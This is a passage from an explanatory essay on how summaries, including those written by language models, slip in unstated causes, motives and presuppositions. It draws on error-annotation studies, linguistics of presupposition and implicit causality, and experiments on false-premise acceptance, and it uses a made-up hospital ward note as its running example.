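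Differences in annotation could explain more of the gap. Ferracane and colleagues had their own linguists mark the GPT-4 and Alpaca summaries, but took the marked passages for BART from earlier projects with other annotators. If those annotators thought "their son" was harmless, they would not have marked it, and it would not be counted in the 1%. The newer models' summaries also tend to be longer, which leaves more room for guesses. An increase from BART to GPT-4 is still likely, but its size is uncertain.

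### Classes too broad to show a motive

Many studies use the error classes of FRANK, a set of annotated news summaries that Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov published in 2021. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, describe it as 2,246 summaries from nine systems, with three annotators whose agreement was 0.58. FRANK has seven classes, and Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, give short definitions of them:

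- **Entity:** the statement is about the wrong person or thing, or names the wrong one as its object.
- **Predicate:** the verb or relation does not match the document.
- **Circumstance:** a detail such as the time is wrong.
- **Coreference:** a pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing, or to nothing.
- **Discourse link:** the summary connects several statements incorrectly.
- **Out of article:** the information is not in the document.
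- **Grammar:** the sentence is too ungrammatical to read.

FRANK's discourse link class is its closest category to causal errors, but it also includes errors in time order. In a summary of Mr Hill's ward note, "He left because the nurse spoke to him" would be a discourse link error, since the note connects the two events only in time. "He left before the nurse spoke to him" would also be one, because it gets the order wrong, though it gives no cause. The total for this class therefore does not show how many errors are about causes.

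Most of the additions in Mr Hill's summary would probably not fall into this class. "Frustrated" is not in the note, so an annotator would likely mark it as out of article, the class that also covers invented dates and surnames. "Refused to wait" could go there too, or under predicate, because the note records only that he left. Annotators could therefore count an invented motive in either class, and it would not be visible in either total.

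Zhong and Litman used FRANK labels on 3,138 sentences from 293 summaries of scientific papers and US government reports to study how errors relate to text structure. The sentences contained 320 labeled errors: 117 entity, 83 grammar, 48 out-of-article, 35 discourse link, 15 predicate, 13 circumstance and nine coreference. Government reports and scientific papers contain many causal claims, so the 35 discourse link errors may well include some false causes, and the 48 out-of-article errors may include others.

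In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) combined FRANK's error classes with the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors. They tested 14 models on nine tasks, including summarising news articles. An automatic checker flagged unsupported statements in the summaries, and they examined 100 of these from the ten models that summarised best. They judged 83 to be intrinsic, meaning the model had mishandled the article, and 17 to be extrinsic, meaning it had brought in something from outside. Eleven of the 17 came from one small model, OLMo-7B. They assigned FRANK classes only to the 83 intrinsic errors, most often for a wrong entity or predicate.

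Additions may be more common than this count suggests, because Ravichander and colleagues discarded statements when it was unclear whether the article entailed them, and that is often unclear for plausible motives. They also use "intrinsic" as Maynez and colleagues do, for errors built from the article's own material, so an invented link between two events the article reports could be among the 83.

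Time is the only gap type that the researchers measure separately. Of a further 50 hallucinated statements from OLMo, 23 (46%) brought in outside information, and seven of those 23 (30.4%) added something about time. A date is easy to recognise as an addition, and the researchers could look for it in the model's training data. They found no evidence there for any of the added facts they searched for.

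Oh, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback*, applied nearly the same classes on a much larger scale. Ten systems, from BART to GPT-4 Turbo, summarised seven kinds of text, including interviews, meetings and medical papers. Llama-3-70B then assigned an error type to each faulty sentence. Out-of-article and entity errors were common, which fits poorly with the 17% in *HALOGEN*. Differences in the texts or the judges could explain the mismatch. Oh and colleagues also report that people agree poorly on such fine labels, with agreement scores below 0.5 in the existing datasets they examined.

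The table below compares the four most detailed sets of counts. "Part of" means that errors of this type fall into a wider class, whose share is in brackets.

| Gap type | Subbiah and colleagues: short stories | Kim and colleagues: books | Asgari and colleagues: consultation notes | Zhong and Litman: papers and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 14% | 11% | 10% | part of discourse link (11%) |
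| Feeling or thought | 22% | 8% | no class | no class |
| Motive or purpose | no class | no class | no class | no class |
| Responsible agent | no class | no class | no class | part of entity (37%) |
| Identity | 17% | part of state (39%) | no class | part of entity (37%) |
| Time | part of setting (9%) | no class | no class | part of circumstance (4%) |
| Action or event | 38% | 32% | no class | part of predicate (5%) |
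| Percentages are shares of | 104 marked passages | labels on 205 claims | 191 sentences | 320 errors |

### Which rankings hold

The figures for causes in the top row are probably similar by coincidence. They range from 10% to 14% wherever causes have their own category, but the figure for short stories would be 26% without Llama. The figure for books excludes claims that were only partly supported, and the figure for consultation notes is partly due to a prompt that discouraged causes. The similar 11% for papers and reports includes errors of time order.

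A better-supported ranking is that errors about what happened outnumber errors about why it happened. The totals were 39 to 15 in one fiction study and 31.5% to 11.2% in the other. The ranking doesn't hold for every model, since Claude 2.1 made nine errors about causes and six about actions. Neither study counted how many causal statements the summaries got right, so the totals don't show which kind of statement is more likely to be wrong.

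Errors about feelings outnumber errors about causes in the short stories, but the order reverses in the books. The two classes overlap enough that a few different decisions by the annotators could change it. Identity and entity errors are common in news, papers and reports, and rarer in the short stories when Llama's errors are excluded. As with the stroke reports, models seem to make the most errors about whatever kind of detail is most common in the text.

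We don't know whether these patterns hold for current models. *LongNovel* is more recent, but its designers deliberately balanced the error types, so its totals can't be used to tell which type is most common in ordinary use. If newer models make fewer mistakes about names and events, errors about causes and feelings could make up a larger share of the total even as their number falls, as in the made-up example of the two systems.

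Of the gap types that matter most for blame, these studies count only causes and feelings separately, and the counts for feelings come entirely from fiction. Motives are split among causes, feelings, actions and general additions. For agents, the closest figure comes from Ferracane and colleagues and concerns referential errors, in which a summary mixes up people or things. In the GPT-4 and Alpaca summaries, 58% of these errors credited a statement or a piece of information to the wrong source, compared with 5% in BART's. That would include a summary that attributed the nurse's words to Mr Hill. A summary that blamed him for the missing bag would more likely count as a circumstantial inference, like a guess about whose son Johnny is.

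## How do presuppositions bring unstated claims into a summary?

A *presupposition* is a claim that a sentence relies on but does not assert. GPT-4's phrase "their son", a guess about Johnny, presupposes that Greg and Betsy have a child, and a reader who only wants to know who is collecting him will probably take that for granted. Similarly, "the delay" in the ward summary presupposes that there was a delay.

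### Triggers and the negation test

Linguists call a word or construction that regularly carries a presupposition a *trigger*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), revised in 2021, lists ten kinds and describes them as a small sample. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026), a study of how models judge such sentences, also mentions "again" and possessive pronouns. Triggers fit easily into a summary, as these made-up sentences about Mr Hill show:

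| Trigger | Sentence | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| "the" (a definite description) | The delay frustrated Mr Hill. | there was a delay |
| a possessive | His outburst upset the nurse. | he had an outburst |
| "stop" | He stopped arguing and left. | he had been arguing |
| "again" | He left without permission again. | he had done so before |
| "regret" | He regretted shouting. | he shouted |
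| "realise" | The nurse realised that he had taken the bag. | he had taken the bag |

The ward note supports nothing in the right-hand column. "Regret" and "realise" are *factive* verbs, which present what follows them as a fact. Because these verbs are natural choices for describing what someone thought or felt, a summary that invents a feeling can also invent an event. For example, "He regretted shouting" adds both the remorse and the shouting.

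One can test whether a claim is a presupposition by negating the sentence and checking whether it still implies the claim. "Mr Hill was not frustrated by the delay" denies the frustration but still implies that there was a delay. "Was Mr Hill frustrated by the delay?" and "Perhaps Mr Hill was frustrated by the delay" also imply the delay. Linguists call this *projection*. Ordinary entailments do not project. For example, "Mr Hill stormed out" entails that he left, but "Mr Hill did not storm out" leaves open whether he left.

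The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends trying several of these variations, because negation alone can mislead. "The pie isn't tasty" suggests that the speaker has tried it, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not. A writer can also cancel a presupposition by denying it, as in "Mr Hill wasn't frustrated by the delay, because there was no delay". This works in a negated sentence, but the affirmative version, "Mr Hill was frustrated by the delay, but there was no delay", is confusing.

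Projection makes summaries harder to correct. If the nurse remembers that Mr Hill was cheerful and changes "frustrated by the delay" to "not frustrated by the delay", the record still presupposes a delay, now in a sentence that a member of staff has checked.

A model can likewise assert an invented cause or presuppose it. In *Types of Lexical Information*, the linguist Charles Fillmore (1968) analyses "because" as asserting a causal connection, so a sentence containing it can be false even if both of its halves are true. "Mr Hill left because the tablets were late" therefore prompts the reader to ask whether that was the reason. "The delay that drove Mr Hill out lasted twenty minutes" asserts only the length of the delay and presupposes that it made him leave. A reader may well check the twenty minutes against the clock times, find that they match, and accept the cause too.

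### Why readers usually go along

In *Common Ground* (2002), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker explains presupposition in terms of what people in a conversation share. A claim is common ground if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives the example of Betty, who emails Fred and Barney separately that she will be in town. Both men now know this, but it becomes common ground between them only if she writes to them together.

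People often presuppose things that are not yet common ground. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob did not know that she had a sister, but he notices that Alice takes this for granted, and he assumes that she is honest and knows whether she has one. So he comes to believe that she has a sister, and this becomes common ground although nobody has said so directly. This adjustment is called *accommodation*. It is normally cooperative, since it spares Alice from separately stating something that Bob would not dispute.

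The philosopher David Lewis (1979), who named accommodation, states the rule in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*. If someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, within certain limits and provided that nobody objects. He compares this with baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four balls (bad pitches). If a batter walks after three, he has broken the rules and the count stays at three. In conversation, by contrast, the score tends to change to make the move correct. That is why "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" sounds odd, because the first half has already established that he has children.

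A written summary easily meets Lewis's condition, because the writer usually isn't there to hear a reader's objection. Bob's reasoning also doesn't apply to the summary, because Alice knows whether she has a sister, while the model has only the note. A reader who accepts "the delay" trusts the summary as if its writer had been on the ward.

The reader then has to work out which delay it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with "John read a book about Schubert and wrote to the author". On a strict definition, accommodation supplies only the existence of an author. The reader concludes that the author wrote this particular book by making a *bridging inference*, a link between two statements. The ward summary never mentions tablets. A colleague who has read the note will probably connect the delay to the tablets, while one who hasn't may imagine a long wait for a doctor.

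Hearers are less likely to accept a presupposition if it is improbable. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) contrast a speaker who has to take "my dog" to the vet with one who has to take "my penguin". Hearers may also object if the information deserves its own announcement. In an example Stalnaker borrows from the linguist Kai von Fintel, a daughter tells her father that she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle, but he did not know she had a fiancé. A presupposition can also fail because the hearer cannot tell who or what is meant, as when someone says out of the blue that Fred is looking for "the person".

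None of these obstacles keeps readers from accepting "the delay". Delays are common in hospitals and hardly news, and readers can connect this one to the two clock times. By contrast, "Mr Hill's knife" would make most readers check the note again. Invented presuppositions are therefore most likely to go unnoticed when they are ordinary.

Even a hearer who spots a false presupposition may let it pass. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice refers to "the man drinking a martini", and Bob knows that the man's glass contains Perrier. If the drink doesn't matter, Bob may go along with her to avoid interrupting the conversation. Similarly, a nurse who knows that the tablets came promptly might leave "the delay" in a summary because she is only using it to trace the bag. Unlike Alice's remark, the summary stays on file, and someone handling a complaint about waiting times may later be misled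 by it.

### Words that assign blame

Verbs can carry presuppositions too, and some presuppose part of a judgment about blame. Fillmore's best-known pair is "accuse" and "criticise". "Harry accused Mary of writing the editorial" presupposes that Harry thought writing it was bad, and asserts that he said Mary wrote it. "Harry criticised Mary for writing the editorial" presupposes that Harry thought Mary wrote it, and asserts that he said writing it was bad.

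A summary can replace "accused" with "criticised" and look like a harmless paraphrase. Suppose a ward note says "The nurse accused Mr Hill of taking the bag", and the summary says that she criticised him for taking it. The original wording leaves open whether he took the bag, but "criticised" presupposes that he did, at least in the nurse's mind, and a hurried reader will probably assume so too.

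Like "accuse", "blame" presupposes that the blamer thinks the outcome is bad and asserts that he or she holds someone responsible. Fillmore points out that a sentence with this verb can be complete without naming the blamer. "Mr Hill was blamed for the missing bag" names a suspect but no accuser, so the reader cannot judge how good the accusation was. "Escape", another of his examples, presupposes that someone was holding the person by force. If a patient simply left, "Mr Hill escaped from the ward" would wrongly imply that the hospital was detaining him, and so would "Mr Hill did not escape".

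Fillmore does not discuss "left", "refused", "ignored" or "admitted" in this paper, but a reader can apply his test to them:

| Summary | Asserts | Presupposes | Merely suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| He left the ward | he went away | he had been on the ward | little about why |
| He refused to stay | he would not stay | someone had asked or told him to stay | defiance |
| He ignored the nurse | he chose not to respond to her | she had said or done something that called for a response | rudeness |
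| He admitted taking the bag | he said that he took it | usually, that he did take it | reluctance and guilt |

The last column contains suggestions that a writer can withdraw without contradiction, which linguists call *implicatures*. For example, a writer can say "He refused to stay, but he was perfectly polite about it." The request to stay is more than a suggestion, because "He refused to stay, although nobody had asked him to" doesn't make sense. "Admitted" is the least certain of the four, because "He did not admit taking the bag" leaves most readers thinking that he took it, yet "He admitted taking the bag, but he was covering for a friend" is not obviously a contradiction.

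The nurse could see that Mr Hill did not answer, but not whether he had heard her. A model that changes "He did not answer" to "He ignored her" therefore adds the claim that he chose not to answer. No presupposition test will reveal this addition, because "ignored" asserts the choice rather than presupposing it.

Only "left" matches the note without adding to it. The original summary's "refused to wait" presupposes that someone asked Mr Hill to wait, which the note does not record. Debating whether his behaviour amounted to a refusal would still assume that request. If the nurse had told him he could go home, the summary would have presented him as disobedient when he had permission to leave.

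People wrote notes of this kind long before language models did. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* gives "non-compliant" as an example of a stigmatising label and warns that staff can copy such terms from one note to the next. Calling a patient either compliant or non-compliant presupposes that someone gave instructions. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a review of research on human-written notes, describes a study in which physicians' notes about Black patients had up to 50% higher odds than notes about White patients of containing stigmatising language, including wording that questions whether a patient is telling the truth. Models learn from human writing, and *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* warns that AI-written notes could spread the same bias. The warning is reasonable, but it is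 not a measurement of how often models choose such words.

### Accepting a false premise and writing a new one

A model can accept a presupposition or introduce one. If a manager asks for a summary of "how Mr Hill reacted to the delay", the request presupposes a delay, and a model that replies "He left" has accommodated that presupposition. If the manager asks only for a summary and the model writes "the delay", the model has introduced the presupposition without knowing that there was a delay, and the reader accommodates it.

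The source can also supply a false premise. Suppose a transcript records Mr Hill's wife asking the nurse, "Why did you keep him waiting?" Her question presupposes a wait, which the nurse might dispute. A summary can faithfully report the question, but it shouldn't refer to "the wait" as a fact on that basis alone.

Two experiments published in 2025 tested whether models accept false premises in a prompt. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker and colleagues wrote 1,104 questions in German. Each presupposed that a politician had done something at another party's conference, such as giving a speech or holding a magic show. They combined 23 presupposition triggers of seven types with three sentence forms (a plain question, a negation and a "possibly"), two levels of plausibility and eight pairings of parties. They asked GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B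 and Mistral-7B every question three times. Human annotators judged whether each answer rejected the false premise, accepted it or was too vague to classify.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested the same models on party policy. Their material came from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German website that helps voters compare their views with the parties' positions. They wrote 882 questions with factive verbs, asking for example whether voters had discovered that a party supported a policy it actually opposed. They also asked about each position directly to test whether the models could identify it correctly.

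| Model | Conferences: rejected | Conferences: accepted | Policies: rejected | Policies: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 10.0% | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 50.0% | 20.7% | 31.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4% | 91.5% | 10.4% | 64.1% |

The remaining answers were vague. GPT-4o's rejection rate in the policy test was less than half its rate in the conference test, probably in part because a wrong policy position is much easier to believe than a magic show at a rival party's conference. Plausibility also had an effect within the conference test, where GPT-4o rejected 94.3% of the improbable scenarios but only 73.7% of the probable ones. People also accept plausible presuppositions more readily, so a model may be more likely to accept a plausible premise like the delay.

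The wording made less difference. GPT-4o accepted 13.8% of the false premises that came with factive verbs and 4.2% of those with quantifiers, but trigger type did not significantly predict acceptance or rejection after the researchers controlled for the other conditions. GPT-4o's rejection rate also stayed between 83% and 85% across the three sentence forms, while Llama's ranged from 9.4% with "possibly" to 20.5% in plain questions. GPT-4o's rejection rate varied more with the parties named. It rejected 91.4% of the premises that paired the Left party with the far-right AfD and 69.7% of those that paired it with the centre-left SPD.

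A false premise in a question can lead a model to invent an explanation. Llama was asked whether the AfD resented the fact that Tino Chrupalla, one of its leaders, had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. No such course had taken place. Llama answered that the party did resent it, and invented criticism from some members, who supposedly saw the course as cooperation with a party they reject.

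Ignorance explains only some of these failures. Lachenmaier and colleagues asked GPT-4o six direct questions about each policy position. Even when it answered all six correctly, it rejected the false premise on all three attempts for only 52.7% of the loaded questions. When it answered four or five correctly, the most common outcome was accepting the premise all three times. The researchers suggest that the models may imitate people's reluctance to contradict each other. As evidence, they note that GPT-4o answered direct questions correctly 89.5% of the time when the right answer was yes, but 63.6% when it was no.

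These rates do not carry over to summaries, because the models had to check each premise against their memory of German politics, whereas a model summarising the ward note has the whole note in its input. Sieker and colleagues also made the conference premises so blatantly false that they expected people to reject them, but they did not test any people. The three models date from 2024, and research has since moved on to newer systems. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) uses questions with several levels of presupposition, but it too puts the premise in the prompt. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) compares how people and models interpret presuppositions in "if" sentences, so it tests reading rather than writing.

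No known study counts the presuppositions that models add to summaries. The nearest evidence is the family guesses that Ferracane and colleagues collected, because possessives such as "their son" and "his daughter" presuppose a relationship. These guesses show that models add new presuppositions, but not how often. The usual error classes would hide such additions, as they hide invented motives. A direct count looks feasible because many presuppositions are triggered by visible words. Annotators could mark each "the", "again" and "realised" in a summary, write out what it presupposes, and look for that claim in the source.

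## How do event order and verb choice suggest a cause?

A summary can suggest a cause that it neither asserts nor presupposes. Two plain sentences are enough:

> Mary poured the water on the bonfire. The fire went out.

Most readers conclude that the water put the fire out, a bridging inference like the one that connects "the delay" to Mr Hill's tablets. The two sentences don't entail this conclusion, because a downpour could have put out the fire just after Mary emptied her bucket. *Filling the gap despite full attention* (Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff, 2019) takes the example from earlier research on reading.

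Readers can make the same kind of inference from the ward note. "A nurse spoke to him. He left the ward at 9:20" gives two events and no reason, but many readers will suppose that he left because of what the nurse said. Different readers may imagine different reasons, such as a quarrel or a discharge. A summary that copies both sentences word for word is faithful to the note, but its readers may still infer a cause.

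### Why readers connect events

Readers seem to look for causes without being asked to. *Causal inference* (Wei and Knoeferle, 2023) reviews experiments in which people read the sentence "The next day his body was covered with bruises" after different sentences about a boy called Joey. They read it fastest if Joey's big brother had just punched him again and again, more slowly if Joey had fallen off his bike, and most slowly if Joey had gone to a neighbour's house to play. The sentence about the bruises stayed the same, so the extra time probably went into connecting it with what came before.

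The order in which events are mentioned affects which one readers take to be the cause. Rohde, Tyler and Carlson (2017), in *Form and function*, asked students how natural sentences sounded, and the 116 whose answers they kept preferred "Clive ran a red light and the policeman pulled Clive over" to the same two clauses in reverse. "And" has no causal meaning of its own, but people usually assume that the event mentioned first happened first, and often that it caused the second. One explanation is Grice's principle that cooperative speakers tell things in an orderly way. If speakers normally follow the order of events, listeners can infer that order from the sentence.

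A summariser can therefore create a motive by moving a clause. In the note, Mr Hill's bag goes missing after he leaves the ward. If the summariser writes "Mr Hill's bag was missing and he left the ward," both facts still come from the note, but many readers will think he left because of the missing bag, perhaps to look for it or in anger at the staff.

### Remembering a cause that nobody showed

People sometimes remember an inferred cause as something they saw. Psychologists test this with photographs of everyday events. *Arousal—But Not Valence—Reduces False Memories at Retrieval* describes one such episode, in which a family is having dinner and a photograph shows a broken bottle on the floor. Participants never see how it broke. Later they look at a picture of a child knocking the bottle over and decide whether it was in the original set. Saying yes is a *causal error*, while saying yes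 to an unseen picture that merely fits the occasion, such as the parents eating pasta, is a *gap-filling error*.

*Working Memory Beats Age* reports that schoolchildren in the first, third and eighth grades said they had seen 39% of the causes they had not been shown in episodes with a positive outcome, 46% in those with a negative outcome and 47% in neutral ones. Some of these answers may have been guesses, so the percentages alone don't show how many false memories came from inferring a cause.

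Papenmeier and colleagues dealt with this problem by changing what came after the missing moment. They took short clips from a televised football match, each showing a player about to kick or throw the ball. From half of the clips they deleted the last four frames, about a sixth of a second, which contained the moment when the player kicked or released the ball. One group of students then saw a continuation that fitted, such as the ball flying across the pitch, and another group saw one that did not, such as players getting ready for a free kick. The researchers told all 64 students in advance which moment might be missing.

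The students who saw the ball in flight were more likely to report a kick or throw that was not in the clip. When the clip did include the kick or throw, the two groups detected it about equally often, so seeing the ball in flight did not simply make students say yes to everything. Their confidence in the false reports was also no lower than their other answers would suggest. An earlier experiment by the same research group found the effect in elite referees, players and novices alike, so expertise doesn't seem to prevent it.

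In a second experiment, with 40 students, a white screen replaced the continuation in half of the clips. False reports rose only when the ball appeared in flight, so people seem to have inferred the kick from its result. If they had predicted it from the run-up, the white screen should have made little difference.

They make fewer errors in the other direction. According to *False Memories for Ending of Events*, people who see an action rarely claim to recognise a picture of a consequence they did not see. In the study's own experiments, participants did extend the endings of videos when they described them from memory, but not when they watched the clips again and marked where they remembered them ending. Writing an incident report from memory is closer to describing a video, so the writer may add an ending that he or she would not claim to recognise in a picture.

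General knowledge contributes to these errors too. Rosendaul, Su and Ceci (2023) review research on memory and age in *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion*. Six-year-olds were more likely than four-year-olds to report correctly that a doctor had checked their heart with a stethoscope, because they knew what usually happens at such visits. The same knowledge can lead a child to report a heart check that never took place. Similarly, an experienced nurse's knowledge of why patients leave wards helps her understand a short note but also gives her more reasons that she might read into it.

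### While reading, or afterwards?

A false memory shows that someone inferred a cause, but not when they inferred it. Psychologists have long disagreed about how much people infer while they read. In *Attentional Competition and Semantic Integration in Low- and High-Span Readers*, Guan, Fraundorf and colleagues (2022) illustrate the two main positions with a sentence about an angry husband who throws a porcelain vase against a brick wall. One position is that readers infer that the vase broke and represent this in the same way as the facts in the text. The other, the *minimalist hypothesis*, is that readers draw an inference only if they need it to make sense of neighbouring sentences or if it comes to mind easily.

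Guan and colleagues found that the inferences readers draw depend on the rest of the story. They gave readers word beginnings to complete, such as "B" for "broke" and "L" for "leave". When the passage dwelt on the wife's threat to leave her violent husband, readers were less likely to think of the vase breaking and more likely to think of her leaving.

Readers are more likely to make a bridging inference than a prediction while reading, because the second sentence gives them something to explain. However, Parra and Radvansky (2026), in *Different kinds of causality in event cognition*, call the research on the direction of inferences "quite mixed". In some experiments, readers reliably look back for causes but do not reliably predict consequences. In others, they do predict consequences, either occasionally and more slowly or only when they form a picture of the whole situation.

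Parra and Radvansky also reanalysed memory data from short stories and novels. People remembered an event better if it had more consequences later in the story, while the number of causes leading up to it mattered much less. Parra and Radvansky suggest that each consequence makes readers think back to the earlier event, which strengthens their memory of it. That would fit with readers making backward links as they read, but the evidence is indirect because the data record what people remembered, not what they were thinking at the time.

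The football experiments provide more direct evidence. When students had to press a key as soon as they saw the kick or throw, the effect was about as strong as when they answered after the clip. People can therefore make the inference within seconds, at least for video. The timing matters for the ward note because a colleague who drew the link on first reading may later remember reading that the nurse upset Mr Hill, and see no reason to check.

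### A second "that"

Small changes in wording can make a causal reading slightly less likely. Rohde and colleagues compared pairs of sentences like this one:

> The paper said that voters had chosen a new mayor and there had been a riot.
>
> The paper said that voters had chosen a new mayor and that there had been a riot.

In the second version, the extra "that" connects the riot more clearly to "said", so the sentence reads more like a list of two things the newspaper reported and less like a story in which the election set off the riot.

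For the first experiment, the researchers wrote 32 sentences of this kind in which the first event might or might not have caused the second. The 37 participants whose answers they kept rated the likelihood of a causal link from 1 to 5. The average was 3.21 without the second "that" and 3.08 with it. Control sentences with "because" averaged 4.70, so the extra word made little difference by comparison.

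A second experiment showed participants both versions side by side. Asked which was more likely to mean that the first event caused the second, they chose the version without the extra "that" 79% of the time. Asked which was more likely to mean that the events were unrelated, they chose the version with it 80% of the time. These figures look much stronger than the ratings, but participants could see that the sentences differed by one word and had to decide what that word was for, whereas an ordinary reader sees only one version.

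Attempts to repeat the rating result had mixed success. Two further rating studies found no significant effect, and one found an effect when "that" was in bold type. In another study, participants judged whether the riot would have happened if the mayor had not been elected, and the extra "that" made no significant difference to their answers. Rohde and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but not large, which seems fair. A summariser that shortens "the nurse reported that Mr Hill complained and that he left" by dropping the second "that" may lead a few readers to infer a cause, but an editor with limited time has more reason to check for "because".

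### Who scared whom, and why

Verbs have a stronger effect. Consider how most people would finish these two sentences:

> Gary scared Anna because...
>
> Gary feared Anna because...

When people complete the sentence "Gary scared Anna because ...", they tend to give a reason to do with Gary, such as "he was violent". When they complete "Gary feared Anna because ...", they tend to give one to do with Anna. This is *implicit causality*, the tendency of a verb to make people look for the cause in one of its participants. The linguist Catherine Garvey and the psychologist Alfonso Caramazza described it in 1974, and the psychologists Roger Brown and Deborah Fish (1983) connected it with the roles that a verb gives to people. In the first sentence, Gary is the *stimulus*, since he produces the fear, and Anna is the *experiencer*, since she feels it. In the second, the roles are reversed. With verbs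 like these, people usually look for the cause in the stimulus, whether it is the subject or the object.

Researchers measure the bias by asking people to complete such sentences and counting whom each reason is about. Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard (2021), in *John praised Mary because he?*, give the usual formula, where *S* is the number of completions that refer back to the subject and *O* is the number that refer back to the object:

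> bias = 100 × (S − O) / (S + O)

If 80 people continue "Gary scared Anna because" with a reason about Gary and 20 with one about Anna, the verb's bias score is 100 × (80 − 20) / 100, or 60. A score of 100 means every reason was about the subject, −100 means every reason was about the object, and 0 means the two were equally common. The best-known English scores cover 305 verbs and come from 96 people.

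A summariser that changes one verb can shift this bias and affect who seems to be at fault, even without adding "because". The ward note records only that a nurse "spoke to" Mr Hill. If the summariser writes that she criticised him, readers will tend to look for the reason in his behaviour, but if it writes that she apologised to him, they will tend to look for it in hers.

Rohde and colleagues' control sentences show how a verb can make a passing detail seem like a cause. Participants read about a manager called Sheila who either lectured or introduced "the texting intern Kevin", then rated how likely it was that his texting was the reason. The average rating was 4.14 out of 5 for verbs like "lectured" and 2.61 for verbs like "introduced", although the description of Kevin was the same. So if a model summarizes "The nurse spoke to Mr Hill, who was on the phone" as "The nurse reprimanded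 Mr Hill, who was on the phone", readers will probably think she reprimanded him for being on the phone, even though the summary doesn't give that as the reason.

### Verb meaning, knowledge or expectation

The first of three main explanations for implicit causality is that the bias is part of the verb's meaning, because the verb determines who is the stimulus and who is the experiencer. In experiments that support this, people who read "John praised Tim because he was a dax" can say who they think the dax is, even though the made-up word "dax" gives them no reason to prefer either man.

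The second explanation relies on knowledge of the world. Wei and Knoeferle point out that someone who reads "David apologized to Linda" may expect to hear what David did to call for an apology. That expectation draws on knowledge of how people behave and goes beyond predicting which of the two will be mentioned next. The "dax" experiments can't entirely rule out this explanation, since a reader who knows what usually earns praise can use that knowledge even when the stated reason is nonsense. It is also hard to separate the meaning of "apologize" from knowledge about apologies.

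According to the third explanation, the bias depends on what readers expect to come next. After reading "John congratulated Emma", people want to know why, and they often give a reason when they continue the story. They do this much less after "John babysat Emma". The connecting word also affects whom readers expect to hear about. The clause after "John amazed Bill because" should be about John, who did something amazing, while the clause after "John amazed Bill so" should be about Bill, who reacts. A verb's bias towards one person therefore depends partly on which question readers expect the next clause to answer.

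A reader could well use all three explanations. The last one matters for summaries because a summariser that replaces "spoke to" with "criticised" raises a question that the note didn't, and a summary that leaves the question open may feel unfinished.

### The same sentences, completed by models

Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tested whether six early language models had the same biases as people. They used the 305 verbs with human scores and made 200 versions of each sentence with different names. For each version, they checked whether the model gave "he" or "she" a higher probability after "because". Each sentence had one male and one female name, so the pronoun showed which person the model connected with the cause.

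GPT and GPT-2, which predict each word from the words before it, matched the human scores only weakly, with a correlation of 0.22 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Four models that use the words on both sides of a position, including BERT, scored between 0.58 and 0.72. Some models favoured the object whatever the verb. After the researchers corrected for this and similar biases, GPT-2's correlation rose to 0.38.

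They then added reasons that conflicted with the verb's bias. In "John criticised Mary because ___ was fed up", the sensible pronoun is "he", but "criticised" favours a reason about Mary. The four models with stronger verb biases made more mistakes on such sentences than on those where the reason matched the bias. People are slower in these cases but usually get them right. In a summary, such a mistake would attach a real reason to the wrong person.

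A model can choose the expected pronoun and still give a poor reason. Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg (2022), in *Implicit causality in GPT-2*, found that GPT-2's pronouns generally followed the verb's bias, except that they were at chance for verbs like "scare" with a female subject. The researchers then had three people rate each of 1,000 complete sentences from GPT-2 on whether the reason was reasonable. Only 32% of the sentences averaged at least 4 ("somewhat agree") on a five-point scale. In one of the poor sentences, a woman surprised a man because he, not she, was wearing a black suit and tie. The researchers had already removed repetitions and replaced offensive sentences, so these faults can't explain the low ratings.

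GPT-2 is now of mainly historical interest, and the large models that followed it write reasons that sound far better.

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave the sentences about Gary and Anna, and similar ones, to ChatGPT and to Vicuna, a smaller open model. They ran each of the 32 items 1,000 times. The table gives the share of completions with a pronoun that referred to the object (Anna in these examples).

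| Start of the sentence | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| "Gary feared Anna because..." | 95% | 89% |
| "Gary scared Anna because..." | 0% | 1% |

Changing the verb almost completely changed which person both models blamed. The results were much the same when Cai and colleagues left out the examples that appear in the original research paper, which makes it less likely that the models picked up the pattern from published studies of implicit causality.

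The same study also tested bridging inferences. ChatGPT read short passages about a woman called Sharon, who was swimming near some rocks, and answered the question "Did she cut her foot?" One version stated that she had. In another, she stepped on a piece of glass and called desperately for help. In a third, she stepped on the glass, and the text then mentioned that she had been looking for her watch.

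ChatGPT answered yes 95% of the time when the passages stated the answer, 51% when they required a bridging inference, and 26% when the second sentence did not suggest the answer. Like people, it was more likely to infer something that would connect two events. But it did not make the inference in about half of the bridging cases, although a cut foot is an obvious reason to call for help after stepping on glass. Vicuna said yes to 25% of the bridging passages and 20% of those that did not suggest the answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

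### Causes further back in a story

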